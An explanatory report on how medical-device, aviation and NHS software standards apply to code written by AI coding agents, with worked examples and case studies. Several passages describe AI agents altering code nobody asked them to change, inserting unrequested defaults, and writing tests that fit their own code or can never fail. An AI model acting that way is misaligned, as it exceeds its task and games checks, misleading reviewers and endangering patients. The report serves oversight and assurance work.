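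Unit verification has a similar problem. The manufacturer has to set acceptance criteria, which for class C software include fault handling, the initialization of variables and behaviour at boundaries, according to LDRA. These criteria are useful for AI-written code. For example, a reviewer who checks what value the weight has before the hospital record arrives should find the unrequested line that fills in 70 kg when the weight is missing. But a coding agent can also mark every variable as correctly initialized on a checklist, and the checklist will look the same whether or not anyone checked.

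If the manufacturer verifies units by testing, it must also evaluate whether the test procedures are adequate. This evaluation is the main protection against an agent that writes tests to fit its own code. However, the manufacturer chooses the evaluator, who could be the programmer who prompted the agent.

Change control matters more with coding agents because they can alter code that nobody asked them to change. A developer at StarFish Medical once asked an AI to write comments for existing code. The AI reactivated a disabled variable, and the result of a calculation became zero. In a pump, that error could stop the delivery of a patient's drug. A change record based on the developer's request would have described the change as harmless. StarFish Medical recommends that a person compare the old and new versions line by line.

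Two other clauses cover how software is made, but neither seems to require an authorship record. Clause 5.8.5 is titled "Document how released software was created", but Eidel's template satisfies it with a procedure, release notes and a list of changes. Clause 5.1.4 requires a plan for the tools used on class C software, which should include a coding agent. That plan would show only that programmers could use the agent, not which functions it wrote. The standard requires the name of the person responsible for running each system test, but it doesn't seem to require the name of each function's author.

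Clause 5.1.12, added in the 2015 amendment, may be more useful. It requires makers of class B and C software to identify the kinds of defect that their "selected programming technology" may introduce, and to show that these do not create unacceptable risk. The committee was presumably thinking of programming languages, but a coding agent is also a programming technology in the ordinary sense, so an auditor could reasonably ask a manufacturer what defects its agent tends to introduce.

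### In-house code, SOUP or a tool?

All of this assumes that the agent's output counts as the manufacturer's own code. Two other readings of the standard lead to different duties.

The definition of medical device software supports the first reading. It covers software developed to be incorporated into the device, and a function that an agent writes for a particular pump fits. The manufacturer can choose its methods, so using an agent does not take the function outside the definition. StarFish Medical takes this view. The main advantage of this reading is that every duty for the relevant class applies. Its weakness is that those duties were written for an author who could explain the code to a reviewer.

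The second reading treats the output as SOUP, software of unknown provenance. A function that an agent has just written for this pump doesn't meet IEC 62304's definition of SOUP, even though the label has some appeal because nobody can say exactly where a model's code came from. The definition covers only generally available components that weren't developed for the device and previously developed components without adequate development records.

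The duties for SOUP would also fit poorly. The manufacturer has to specify what the component must do and what hardware and software it needs, and check any published lists of its known faults. Nobody publishes such a list for a function that exists in only one pump. The manufacturer also wouldn't have to produce a detailed design for the component, so under this reading, it could avoid that work by failing to keep records. The 2015 amendment rules out the extreme case with a note that a complete device software system can't be SOUP.

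SOUP is still the right label for some of what an agent produces. An open-source library that the agent adds to the pump's software is SOUP, as Innolitics applies the term. The label could also fit a function that a contractor generated for another product two years ago without keeping records.

The standard's rules for "legacy software" let a manufacturer make up for missing records of products already on sale with a gap analysis and, at a minimum, system test records. A manufacturer that had already shipped undocumented AI-written code might claim to qualify, but the claim should fail because IEC added these rules for software designed before the current version of the standard existed.

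Under the third reading, the coding agent is a tool that the manufacturer must validate under its quality system, the procedures it uses to control its work. Because this reading is about the agent, it can apply alongside either of the others. The next question is what the FDA expects of such tools.

### Does the coding agent need validation?

Since 2 February 2026, US rules for device makers have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for their quality systems. The standard requires manufacturers to validate software that they use in production or in the quality system. On 3 February, the FDA issued the latest version of its advice on how to do this, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). It recommends more testing where a software failure could make a device unsafe, and less where it could not.

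The guidance doesn't cover the verification or validation of software in the device itself. Its subject is the software around the device, such as a program that controls the temperature of a moulding machine or keeps track of complaints. AI tools are within its scope when manufacturers use them for this kind of work, but none of its worked examples is about a coding assistant. Whether an agent falls under the guidance seems to depend on the job:

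1. An agent that writes the pump's rate calculation is helping to design the device. The guidance does not appear to cover this.
2. An agent that writes a program for testing finished pumps in the factory is helping to create production software. The factory program needs validation, and a lot of it if the program accepts or rejects pumps without human review. The agent itself might count as a supporting tool, for which the FDA usually expects less work.
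3. An agent that fills in test records or traceability tables might be "maintaining a quality record", a use that requires validation. This is arguable when the records concern the design of the device.

The closest example in the guidance is a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer run code one step at a time. A manufacturer uses it while writing software that manages corrective actions, then removes all trace of it. The FDA considers the debugger outside the quality-system requirements but still recommends a proportionate check that the tool works.

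I doubt a careful auditor would accept a manufacturer's argument that a coding agent is the same kind of tool as a debugger, on the grounds that both are off-the-shelf products that help a programmer and don't ship with the device. Unlike a debugger, the agent writes code that stays in the pump. The example also concerns software for the quality system, which is very different from software that sets a drug's flow rate.

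Validating a coding agent could reasonably add to the checks on its output, but it is a poor substitute for them. Suppose a manufacturer gave the agent a hundred sample tasks and it got 98 right. That result would help the manufacturer decide how closely to review the agent's work, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had written the rate calculation correctly. The supplier might also replace the model the following week, and the result might not apply to the new one.

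The first reading therefore seems the best supported. AI-written code for a device is the manufacturer's own code, any libraries that come with it are SOUP, and the agent belongs in the development plan.

### What an FDA reviewer receives

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) sets out the documentation manufacturers should send the agency before a device goes on sale. A device needs the Enhanced level of documentation if a software failure could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. Otherwise the Basic level is enough.

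To determine how much documentation the FDA requires, the manufacturer assesses risk before counting any safeguards, whereas under IEC 62304 it counts external safeguards first. A pump maker that lowered its rate calculation to class A because a nurse checks the result would therefore still have to give the FDA Enhanced documentation, including unit test reports that class A does not require.

At both levels, a reviewer receives:

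- the reasons for choosing the documentation level
- a description of the software
- the risk management file
- the software requirements
- diagrams of the architecture
- information about development and maintenance practices
- a summary of testing, with full procedures and results for the system tests
- a history of tested versions
- a list of unresolved faults.

The Enhanced level adds the detailed design, the complete configuration management and maintenance plans, and full procedures and results for unit and integration tests.

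The list does not include source code or any statement of who or what wrote it. The FDA does ask how a manufacturer developed any machine-learning models in the device, but a pump with a conventional rate calculation has none. The agency also names code inspection as a form of verification, but does not ask for a separate record of it. Reviewers can request more information, and that could include the code. But they would need a reason to ask, and a neat set of passing tests does not provide one.

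Even the development plan may not reach the FDA. Instead of describing its development practices, a company can declare that it conforms to the relevant parts of IEC 62304. A pump maker could name its coding agent in the plan, as the standard requires for class C software, and send the FDA a declaration that doesn't mention the agent. An FDA inspector visiting the company could ask for the plan, but the reviewer who decides whether to clear the pump might never see it.

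The FDA does warn manufacturers that design records created retrospectively, or long after the work, "could raise concerns" about whether a company has adequate control of its design process. Coding agents make late records harder to detect. They can reconstruct in an afternoon a design history that once took months, and a reviewer who sees only the finished documents may have no way to tell when they were written.

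### Is evidence around the code enough?

Innolitics holds that compliance depends on the evidence that accompanies code, and it has a method for adding that evidence to AI-written prototypes. It imagines a group of cardiologists who use a language model to write a program that detects early signs of heart failure in data from a wearable sensor. The program works on their test data, but it has no documentation, handles errors badly and relies on libraries that nobody has checked. Innolitics would keep the core of the program, though many consultants would tell the cardiologists to start again. It would write requirements for the program, analyse the hazards, replace unsafe libraries and test it thoroughly. It would also wrap the program in code that checks its inputs and outputs as it runs.

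In support, Innolitics notes that many in the industry once believed the FDA would accept only projects that finished each stage before starting the next. The agency went on to clear devices from companies that worked in short cycles, because those companies could produce the same evidence at a different pace. This is a fair argument against the view that the FDA will reject AI-written code on principle. It has less bearing on whether the code is safe, because programmers who worked in short cycles still wrote the code themselves and could explain it to a reviewer.

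StarFish Medical is stricter. It tells developers to discard any AI-written code they don't understand, even if it works for its intended use, because they won't be able to maintain it and it may do things they haven't noticed. Under this rule, the cardiologists could keep their program only if an engineer studied it well enough to understand it, which might take as long as rewriting it.

The companies agree more than they first appear to. Innolitics accepts that the evidence "has to actually be true of the code", and its own rules for coding agents include short, simple functions and a defined review step. They disagree about whether anyone can establish this mainly by treating the program as a black box and testing what it does. Tests show how code behaves in the cases that somebody thought to try. A tester who doesn't know that the rate calculation fills in 70 kg for a missing weight has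 no particular reason to test it with the weight missing.

For class A software, IEC 62304 allows the black-box approach. For class C, it requires a detailed design and criteria for the internals of each unit, which a manufacturer probably could not meet honestly if none of its engineers understood the code. But the standard does not explicitly require anyone to understand it. A manufacturer could have one model write the rate calculation and another complete the review, and an auditor might find every record in place.

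## What does DO-178C require of aircraft code written by AI?

The rules for aircraft makers are similar to those for medical devices, but stricter. RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C in December 2011 with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which calls the same text ED-12C. Like IEC 62304, it predates coding agents and has no provisions about them. A joint user group publishes papers that clarify DO-178C and its companion documents, but none of the 26 public papers on RTCA's *Forum for Aeronautical Software* page has AI in its title.

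### From industry document to means of compliance

Aviation regulations require an aircraft's systems to be safe, and the manufacturer must show the certification authority that its software complies. In advisory circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to show this. Neither DO-178C nor the circular is mandatory, but a company that uses the circular to show compliance must follow it in all applicable respects.

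A manufacturer could propose another way to certify AI-written code, such as a huge programme of simulated flights. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart of the FAA circular, the alternative would have to ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA would have to approve it for each product. Most companies will probably find it easier to follow DO-178C.

Following DO-178C means satisfying every objective for the software's level, but companies have more freedom in how they do so. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), from a NASA project that wrote out the reasoning behind the standard as an assurance case, treats the activities it describes as suggestions, because applicants may adopt alternatives. These requirements do not rule out using a coding agent.

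The NASA project also found that, for many objectives, neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explain why meeting them is enough. The committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were needed, but there was little agreement about the specific reasons. Without a recorded reason for an objective, it is hard for anyone applying the standard to AI-written code to tell whether the objective relies on a person having written the code.

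### How failure effects set the software level

Safety engineers determine, in a process separate from software development, what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed. The worst effect sets the software level. The figures below come from *What is DO-178C?*, a guide by Ansys, which sells tools for writing airborne software. The last column shows how much of the code the tests must exercise.

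| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: possible deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and individual conditions |
| B | Hazardous: several injuries or deaths possible | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major: discomfort or minor injury, reduced safety margins | 62 | 5 | Statements |
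| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, inconvenience for passengers | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

The passenger entertainment system is typically level E, so DO-178C sets no objectives for it, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

At level D, engineers must show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, but DO-178C does not require anyone to review the source code. Class A medical software has the same gap, and it is tolerable here for the same reason, provided the software was assigned the right level. Holloway and Graydon point out that critical errors are more likely to get through if the safety engineers get the level wrong.

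Level C is more worrying because verification doesn't have to be independent. Engineers have to review the code and test every statement, but the five objectives that require independence concern quality assurance, which checks whether the team followed its own plans. Holloway and Graydon list 13 verification objectives that require independence at level B but not at level C, including the check that the source code complies with its requirements. An engineer who prompts a coding agent to write level C code could therefore also review that code and write its tests. An engineer who writes the code by hand could do the same, but would at least understand it to begin with.

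### One requirement, from words to tests

Ground spoilers are panels on top of an airliner's wings. The crew arms them during the approach, and they rise after landing. They cut the wing's lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so that the brakes work. If the spoilers rose fully just before landing, the aircraft could crash, so this example assumes that the software controlling them is level A.

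Development under DO-178C proceeds in steps, which *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) sets out. Engineers turn system requirements into high-level requirements for the software, then into an architecture and low-level requirements, then into source code, and finally load the compiled program onto the aircraft's computer. A simplified version for the spoilers might look like this:

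- **High-level requirement:** Raise the spoilers when the crew has armed them and either the main landing gear is compressed or the main wheels are spinning.
- **Low-level requirement:** Set `deploy` to true if and only if `armed` is true and either `compressed` is true or `wheel_speed` is above 40 knots.
- **Source code:** `deploy = armed && (compressed || wheel_speed > 40);`

In the programming language C, `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or".

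Engineers check each high-level requirement before anyone writes code from it. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists seven objectives for this check. The requirement must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, suit the target computer, be verifiable, conform to the project's standards and trace to a system requirement, and any algorithm in it must be accurate. Level D software has to meet only three: compliance, accuracy with consistency, and traceability.

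A coding agent could write the line of C from the low-level requirement. A reviewer then checks the code against the requirement and the coding standard, and confirms that the code and the requirement link to each other. At level A, the reviewer can't be the code's author. Someone also writes tests from the low-level requirement, including robustness tests with abnormal inputs, such as an impossible wheel speed from a broken sensor.

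An agent may also decide something that the requirements leave open. For example, it might treat a missing wheel speed as "spinning" so that the spoilers still rise if the sensor fails after landing. If the sensor failed in flight, the same choice could raise the spoilers too early. DO-178C calls a requirement that adds behaviour beyond the higher-level requirements a *derived requirement*, and developers must send it to the safety engineers. This is a useful safeguard, but only if somebody notices the agent's choice and records it. If the agent drafts both the code and the low-level requirements, it could include the choice in a list so long that reviewers miss it.

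### Independent of whom?

According to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper on DO-178C, the person who wrote the source code can't also write the tests for low-level requirements. The two people can work for the same company and report to the same manager. The code's author may, however, write the tests for high-level requirements.

Suppose one engineer prompts an agent to write the spoiler code, and a colleague prompts the same agent to write the tests. The records would show two names, but the agent could make the same mistake in both, as in the pump example. A careful auditor should reject this arrangement unless the colleague works out the expected results from the requirement herself. DO-178C allows a tool to provide independence in place of a person, but the tool's checking has to be equivalent to a person's, which leads to the rules on tool qualification.

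### What full coverage means

DO-178C requires engineers to derive tests from requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. This helps catch unrequested code added by an AI agent, because tests based on the requirements will often fail to run it. The code then shows up as a gap in coverage, and someone has to add a requirement, remove the code or otherwise explain it. If an agent instead reads the code and writes tests to run every line, it can reach full coverage without revealing that some of the code has no requirement.

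The spoiler code contains the decision "armed and (gear compressed or wheels spinning)". A single test that makes the decision true could run every statement. Decision coverage, which levels A and B require, also needs a test that makes it false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, which requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself.

Three conditions have eight possible combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough:

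| Test | A: armed | B: compressed | C: spinning | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Raise |
| FTF | False | True | False | Stay down |
| TFF | True | False | False | Stay down |
| TFT | True | False | True | Raise |

Three pairs of tests each change one condition and get a different result: TTF and FTF for A, TTF and TFF for B, and TFT and TFF for C. If the agent had left out wheel speed and written "A and B", TFT would expose the fault. Decision coverage alone might miss it, because TTF and FTF are enough to satisfy that requirement and the faulty code passes both.

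The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions. A decision with 20 independent conditions has 1,048,576 combinations, but as few as 21 tests can achieve full MC/DC.

Even so, full MC/DC can miss a simple coding error. Suppose the agent leaves out the brackets and writes `armed && compressed || wheel_speed > 40`. C evaluates "and" before "or", so this means "(A and B) or C", and the spoilers rise whenever wheel speed exceeds 40, armed or not. This code passes all four tests, and they still achieve full MC/DC on it. Replacing FTF with FFT gives another valid set that catches the fault, because the code raises spoilers that should stay down. A reviewer with the requirement open would probably notice the missing brackets too. For this decision, it would be sensible to run all eight combinations.

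Coverage does not reveal a missing requirement. If the crew decides to take off again after touching down, the wheels are still spinning as the aircraft leaves the ground, so the software keeps the spoilers up when the wings need lift. The requirement should have accounted for the thrust levers, which the crew pushes forward to take off. The code meets the requirement as written, and every test passes at full coverage.

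Holloway and Graydon stress that the system requirements come from outside DO-178C, so a company may follow the standard perfectly and correctly implement bad requirements. They warn that DO-178C alone would poorly serve software teams that write their own requirements. A small drone company that asks a coding agent for both the requirements and the code would be in that position.

### When a tool needs qualification

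*Tool qualification* is the process of showing that engineers can rely on a tool where they do not otherwise check its output. DO-178C determines whether a tool needs qualification and how demanding that qualification should be, and a companion document, DO-330, describes how to do it. The main rule is that a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software that has no official force.

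Compilers show how the rule works. A compiler translates source code into the program that runs on the aircraft, so a faulty one could introduce a fatal error. Most projects nevertheless use an unqualified compiler because they test the compiled program.

If a tool does need qualification, its level depends on the software level and on three criteria:

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
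|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: The tool could miss an error, and the company also relies on it to drop or reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: The tool could miss an error, but the company relies on it only for the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

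TQL stands for tool qualification level, and TQL-1 is the most demanding. The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 76 objectives at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5. At TQL-5, the company treats the tool as a black box and needs no evidence of how it was developed.

Whether criterion 2 or 3 applies depends on what the company does with the tool's result. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013), a guide by a certification consultant, gives the example of a tool that checks whether source code follows the coding standard. If the company uses it only for that, criterion 3 applies. Criterion 2 would apply if a company used an analysis tool to search for arithmetic errors and then dropped some of its robustness tests because the tool found none. The company would then be removing one of the several layers of checking that DO-178C relies on.

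### A coding agent, a test writer and a reviewer

A language model could fill any of these roles in the spoiler project. Each has a different answer under the rules for level A:

| Use of the model | Engineers fully verify its output | Engineers rely on its output |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the code | No qualification | Criterion 1, TQL-1 |
| Writes the tests | No qualification | Criterion 3, TQL-5, or criterion 2, TQL-4, if they drop other work |
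| Reviews the code | No qualification, but little time saved | Criterion 3, TQL-5, or criterion 2, TQL-4, if they drop other work |

A coding agent is the easiest case because the project already has to review and test the agent's code. If engineers do all the review and testing themselves, the agent needs no qualification. Its legal position is much the same as an unqualified compiler's.

Someone also needs to check tests written by a model, because a worthless test can still pass. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) shows a model-written test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected answer by calling the function it is testing, so it compares the function with itself and can never fail. This flaw is obvious to an engineer who reads the test but can't be seen from the results alone.

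The rules are harder to apply to a model that reviews code. An engineer can check a reported fault in a few minutes, but has to review the code again to verify a report that it is fine. A company can use such a model without qualifying it as a tool if the model is an extra check alongside a human reviewer, but has to qualify it before using it to save the reviewer time.

If a company had one model write the code and another review it to avoid human work, the reviewing model would need to be qualified. According to Pothon, DO-330's supporting material says that a company using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one also has to consider whether one error could affect both. The company could avoid this by using separate development teams or dissimilar technical approaches, but a shared error would be difficult to rule out for two language models with overlapping training data.

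### Why qualifying a language model is hard

Seres considers qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs" and recommends using them as unqualified tools whose output engineers track and review. His company, Astra Labs, sells software that works this way, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the rules give good reasons to agree with him, at least for models that write code.

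A common objection is that language models give different answers to the same question. *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007), written for the FAA under the previous edition of the standard, discusses an often-repeated rule that only deterministic tools can qualify, meaning tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. A company might be able to meet this definition by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers with the random element switched off. But this would not prevent errors, because the model could still write correct code from one requirement and faulty code from a slightly reworded version of it.

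A more serious obstacle is that TQL-1 requires the tool's developers to write requirements covering all of its functions and then verify the tool against them. Nobody can write down the rules by which a language model turns English requirements into C, because its developers trained it on examples instead of programming it with rules. A coding agent might pass thousands of sample tasks, but without a specification, nobody could tell which other tasks those samples represent.

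Frequent updates also make qualification harder. Pothon explains that a company can reuse an earlier qualification without further work only if, among other things, the tool's version is the same. A new version needs an analysis of what changed and may need new tests. That is manageable for a compiler with release notes, but a model supplier may retrain the whole model, and an aircraft maker could not then work out from any list of changes which of its earlier tests still count. A company could freeze one version for the length of a project, but the model would be several years out of date by the end.

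Qualification also applies only to a particular project. A supplier can prepare a package of evidence for many customers, but it can't sell a coding agent as "DO-330 qualified" for every aircraft.

The case against qualifying a reviewing model at TQL-5 is weaker. Nobody would need to explain how the model works. DO-178C requires confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces, which here is fallible human review. A company could reasonably argue for qualifying a fixed model that reliably found more faults than human reviewers. It would still have to define which faults the model should find, show that the model finds them in this project's code, and address the possibility that it misses the faults a related coding agent tends to make.

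For now, full verification is the practical route for AI-written code. Kornecki likewise wrote of older development tools that companies had no incentive to spend heavily on qualifying a tool when checking its output took less effort and gave the same result. A coding agent may write the spoiler code in seconds, but the project still has to review, test and trace it, which limits the savings. A company under pressure to show savings from AI will be tempted to cut back on those steps.

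### Generators that follow fixed rules

Aircraft makers have long used machines to write code. Engineers draw a model of the software as a diagram, with blocks for inputs, logic and outputs, and a program called an automatic code generator translates it into source code. The diagram for the spoilers would have an "or" block that takes inputs from the gear and the wheels, and an "and" block that combines its output with the arming switch.

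Pothon calls such generators the principal and perhaps only example of a tool under criterion 1. Qualifying one takes about as much effort as developing airborne software. The generator's requirements define every translation rule, and its developers verify the rules and test that the generator follows them. A company that uses the qualified generator can then claim credit for most of the source code checks without reviewing each generated file, which saves a lot of repeated work. It still has to confirm that the generator processed every part of the diagram and measure the code's running time and memory use.

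With further evidence, the company may also be able to replace some tests of the code with tests of the generator on a representative set of diagrams. The generator always turns the same "or" block into the same code, so if it handles brackets correctly in the sample, there is good reason to expect it to do so everywhere. This reasoning fails for a language model, which can omit the brackets even after including them a hundred times.

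A qualified generator guarantees only that the code matches the diagram, so if the diagram leaves out the thrust levers, the code will too. A company could let a language model draw the diagrams and a qualified generator produce the code, which would prevent the bracket error. Engineers would then have to check the diagrams as thoroughly as they would otherwise check AI-written code, although a diagram may be easier to read. The company could also use a language model to help write a conventional code generator and then qualify the generator, since engineers could inspect its rules however they were written.

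### What the certification authority sees

The certification authority gets involved much earlier than the FDA usually does. Before most of the work begins, the company writes a *plan for software aspects of certification*, which states the software level, how the company will meet the objectives and which tools need qualification. At the end, the company submits an index that identifies the exact software version and a *software accomplishment summary*, which reports how the work compared with the plan and which problems remain open.

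Other records stay with the company, but the FAA and EASA can ask for any of the data that DO-178C describes. These data include the source code, test results, problem reports and trace data, according to the list of contents in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). Either authority could therefore request the spoiler code without a special procedure.

Auditors also examine the project while it is under way. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes designated engineering representatives, evaluators whom the authorities accredit and oversee. They assess the work at four stages: planning, development, verification and final certification. An auditor typically picks a few requirements and follows each one through the design, code, tests and results.

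Audits during development make it harder to invent records afterwards. If a coding agent wrote the code first and the low-level requirements later, an auditor who visited in between might find the code without its requirements. But an agent can also shorten months of development to days, so the whole sequence could happen between two visits. Scrutiny also varies, and the FAA may choose not to take part in this liaison at all. The company then satisfies the relevant objectives by producing the required records.

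The authority may not learn which code a model wrote. The company should list a coding agent among its development tools and explain why it does not need qualification, but the explanation can be one sentence saying that engineers verify all of the agent's output. No objective requires an authorship record for each function, and the company can report full compliance in its accomplishment summary without one. Seres recommends tracing every item that a model produced and recording whether an engineer has reviewed it, because otherwise the company can't show that it used an unqualified tool properly. An auditor could reasonably ask for such a record, since the agent is exempt from qualification only if engineers have done that review.

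## Who checks AI-written code in a hospital's own IT?

Makers of pumps and aircraft have to convince an outside authority that their software is safe. Hospitals also write software, but usually nobody outside the hospital looks at it before staff start using it. A large hospital buys its electronic health record from a vendor, then spends years adding to it. Most of the additions are small, and many are made by people who don't consider themselves programmers.

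| Software | What it does | How a fault could reach a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Carries messages between systems, such as blood results from the laboratory to the record | It matches patients by name and birth date, and files a result in a stranger's record |
| Order set | Bundles the usual drugs and tests for a condition, so that a doctor can order them together | It offers an adult dose on a children's ward |
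| Alert rule | Warns of an allergy or a dangerous result | It looks for a drug's old code and stays silent |
| Dose calculator, often a spreadsheet | Works out a dose or an infusion rate | It takes pounds for kilograms |
| Database query | Lists the patients who need something | It leaves some of them out |
| Script | Moves or reformats data, often overnight | It stops halfway and reports success |

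Faults in queries are especially easy to miss. Suppose a radiology department wants a weekly list of patients whose scans showed a lung nodule and who have no follow-up scan booked. A clerk asks a coding agent to write the query and include each patient's family doctor. The agent combines the scans and doctors tables with an ordinary SQL `JOIN`, which keeps only patients who have an entry in both. (A `LEFT JOIN` would keep every patient and leave the doctor's name blank where it is missing.) If 40 patients need a follow-up and three of them have no registered doctor, the list shows 37. The clerk would have to notice that three patients are missing, whereas a nurse who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot can at least see the number and question it.

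### Two failures of conventional software

The next two failures happened in vendors' products and didn't involve AI. In both, people had wrongly matched codes and locations between systems, and hospitals do a lot of that kind of matching themselves.

In October 2020 a hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to switch to a new health record system made by Cerner, which Oracle later bought. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) explains how the system failed to deliver some doctors' orders. A doctor who ordered a scan or an appointment had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The software could deliver the order only if someone had matched that location to that type of order, but the list also included unmatched locations. If the doctor picked one of those, the system accepted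 the order without warning and sent it to an "unknown queue" that hospital staff could not see. The VA's old record system would have alerted the doctor and refused the order.

Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported missing orders because patients had been asking why nobody had scheduled their scans. Cerner found more than 2,000 lost orders the next day. By June 2021 the total was over 11,000, including 8,531 for radiology. VA clinicians made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events, of which two were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor (no injury and no extra care). In one of the major cases, the system lost an order for psychiatric follow-up for a homeless man at risk of suicide. He later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand and was hospitalized.

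Eighteen councils of specialists from the VA and Cerner had worked out which functions needed further development. But the VA Office of Inspector General found no evidence that Cerner had given the VA usable information about the queue before launch, although customers had been discussing it on a Cerner help forum since 2014. The investigators also found no policy or standard on how the new record should process orders.

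The VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report, blaming most unfilled orders on human error and arguing that the radiology orders should not count. The inspector general rejected both points. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning in February 2022. In June 2022 a VA executive told the investigators that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the investigators had checked it that morning and found 522.

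The English case did less harm but lasted longer. QRISK2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and general practitioners use the score as part of their overall assessment. The company TPP built the calculator into SystmOne, its record system for general practices. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*, TPP said that some clinical codes were missing before the integration, and that translating the calculator's codes into those used by SystmOne introduced further errors. The calculator could therefore miss an entry in a patient's record.

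TPP identified the errors in April 2016. According to an NHS account published by Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, scores since 2009 might be wrong. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the patient's details got the right score, and so did anyone who used the online version. The formula was correct, but the fault was in the automatic transfer from the record, as it was for the pump that received weights in pounds. A tester who entered values by hand would therefore have seen only correct scores.

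The MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, said that scores could have been too high or too low and that the overall risk to patients was low. TPP expected that only a "handful" of patients would need to see their doctor again because their corrected scores crossed a treatment threshold. The regulator had the tool switched off, and Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that the MHRA would also investigate whether the tool should have stayed on for so long.

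At the VA, patients noticed the problem within days because they were waiting for a scan. The QRISK2 errors persisted for about seven years, perhaps because nobody expects a particular risk score and 12% looks as plausible as 18%.

### Who is building these tools now

Coding agents let hospital staff build such software without knowing how to program. Ong (2026) calls this "democratising bespoke software development" in *Vibe coding for clinicians*. There is little published evidence on how often it happens, and the most detailed figures come from a company with a commercial interest.

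Paubox's *The 2026 benchmark for building with AI in healthcare* (2026) surveyed 151 healthcare leaders about their organizations' use of AI coding tools. Paubox sells encrypted email to healthcare organizations and advertises it in the report. IT staff built things with these tools at 84% of the organizations, developers at 58%, operations or administrative staff at 53% and clinical staff at 38%. Three-quarters of the organizations had built at least six internal tools, scripts or integrations with AI help in the past year, and more than a third had built 21 or more.

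Paubox also reports that 80% had put patient-facing "AI-assisted tools" into production, but that phrase could include chatbots as well as conventional programs that a model wrote. Of the leaders, 88% described their adoption of AI coding as formal and organization-wide, but in Paubox's October 2025 research, 85% of healthcare IT leaders suspected staff of using unauthorized AI tools, so leaders may not know what their staff build. The survey is too small and too close to a sales pitch to show how common AI-written hospital software is. It is better evidence that people outside engineering departments build much of it, since IT leaders would have little reason to invent that.

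Evidence on hospital policies mostly concerns generative AI as a whole, not AI-written code. In a March 2026 poll of 355 doctors and nurses reported by TechTarget, only 27% said their organization had a published policy on generative AI. EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* describes a December 2025 survey of 518 healthcare providers and administrators, in which 17% admitted using AI tools their organization had not approved. About one in ten said they had used an unauthorized tool for direct patient care. A hospital is unlikely to know which scripts were written by chatbots if it doesn't know which chatbots its staff use.

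### The United States

Since 2016, American device law has excluded much of this software, including programs for hospital administration, many functions of electronic health records, and programs that only store, transfer or display data. An interface that carries orders from a ward to the radiology department is therefore generally not a device. The exclusions depend mainly on what the software does, but software that only moves data can still cause harm when it fails, for example by losing 11,000 orders.

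A dose calculator or an alert rule does more than move data, but it may fall under the device exclusion for decision support that clinicians can check. Even when a tool counts as a device, the FDA does not treat a licensed practitioner who writes an app solely for use in their own practice as a manufacturer. It is less clear whether that policy covers a hospital IT department that writes a tool for 2,000 nurses.

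A federal programme certifies electronic health record products as vendors present them, which leaves out the order sets, rules and scripts that a hospital adds afterwards. Private accreditors also inspect hospitals, and they might well ask to see a hospital's AI policy, since *AI Governance in Health Care*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists accreditation among the reasons for hospitals to set up AI governance. Reviewing the code itself, such as the query behind a radiology list, would be a very different kind of inspection. None of these three forms of oversight appears to include checking whether a model wrote the code.

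### England

England has safety standards specifically for health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to organizations that deploy and use the software. Both require a process for managing clinical risk, and manufacturers must also keep safety documentation and appoint a *clinical safety officer*, who reviews the hazards and signs off the system. NHS England's *DCB0129* covers organizations responsible for developing and maintaining health IT. On that wording, a hospital that writes its own dose calculator has to meet both standards, as manufacturer and user.

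Health bodies must only "have regard to" the standards DCB0129 and DCB0160, which means they must take them into account but can depart from them for good reason. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, which has allowed mandatory information standards since July 2025 and has allowed them to bind IT suppliers since February 2026. Neither change applies to the current versions, which date from 2018, but future versions will probably use the new powers.

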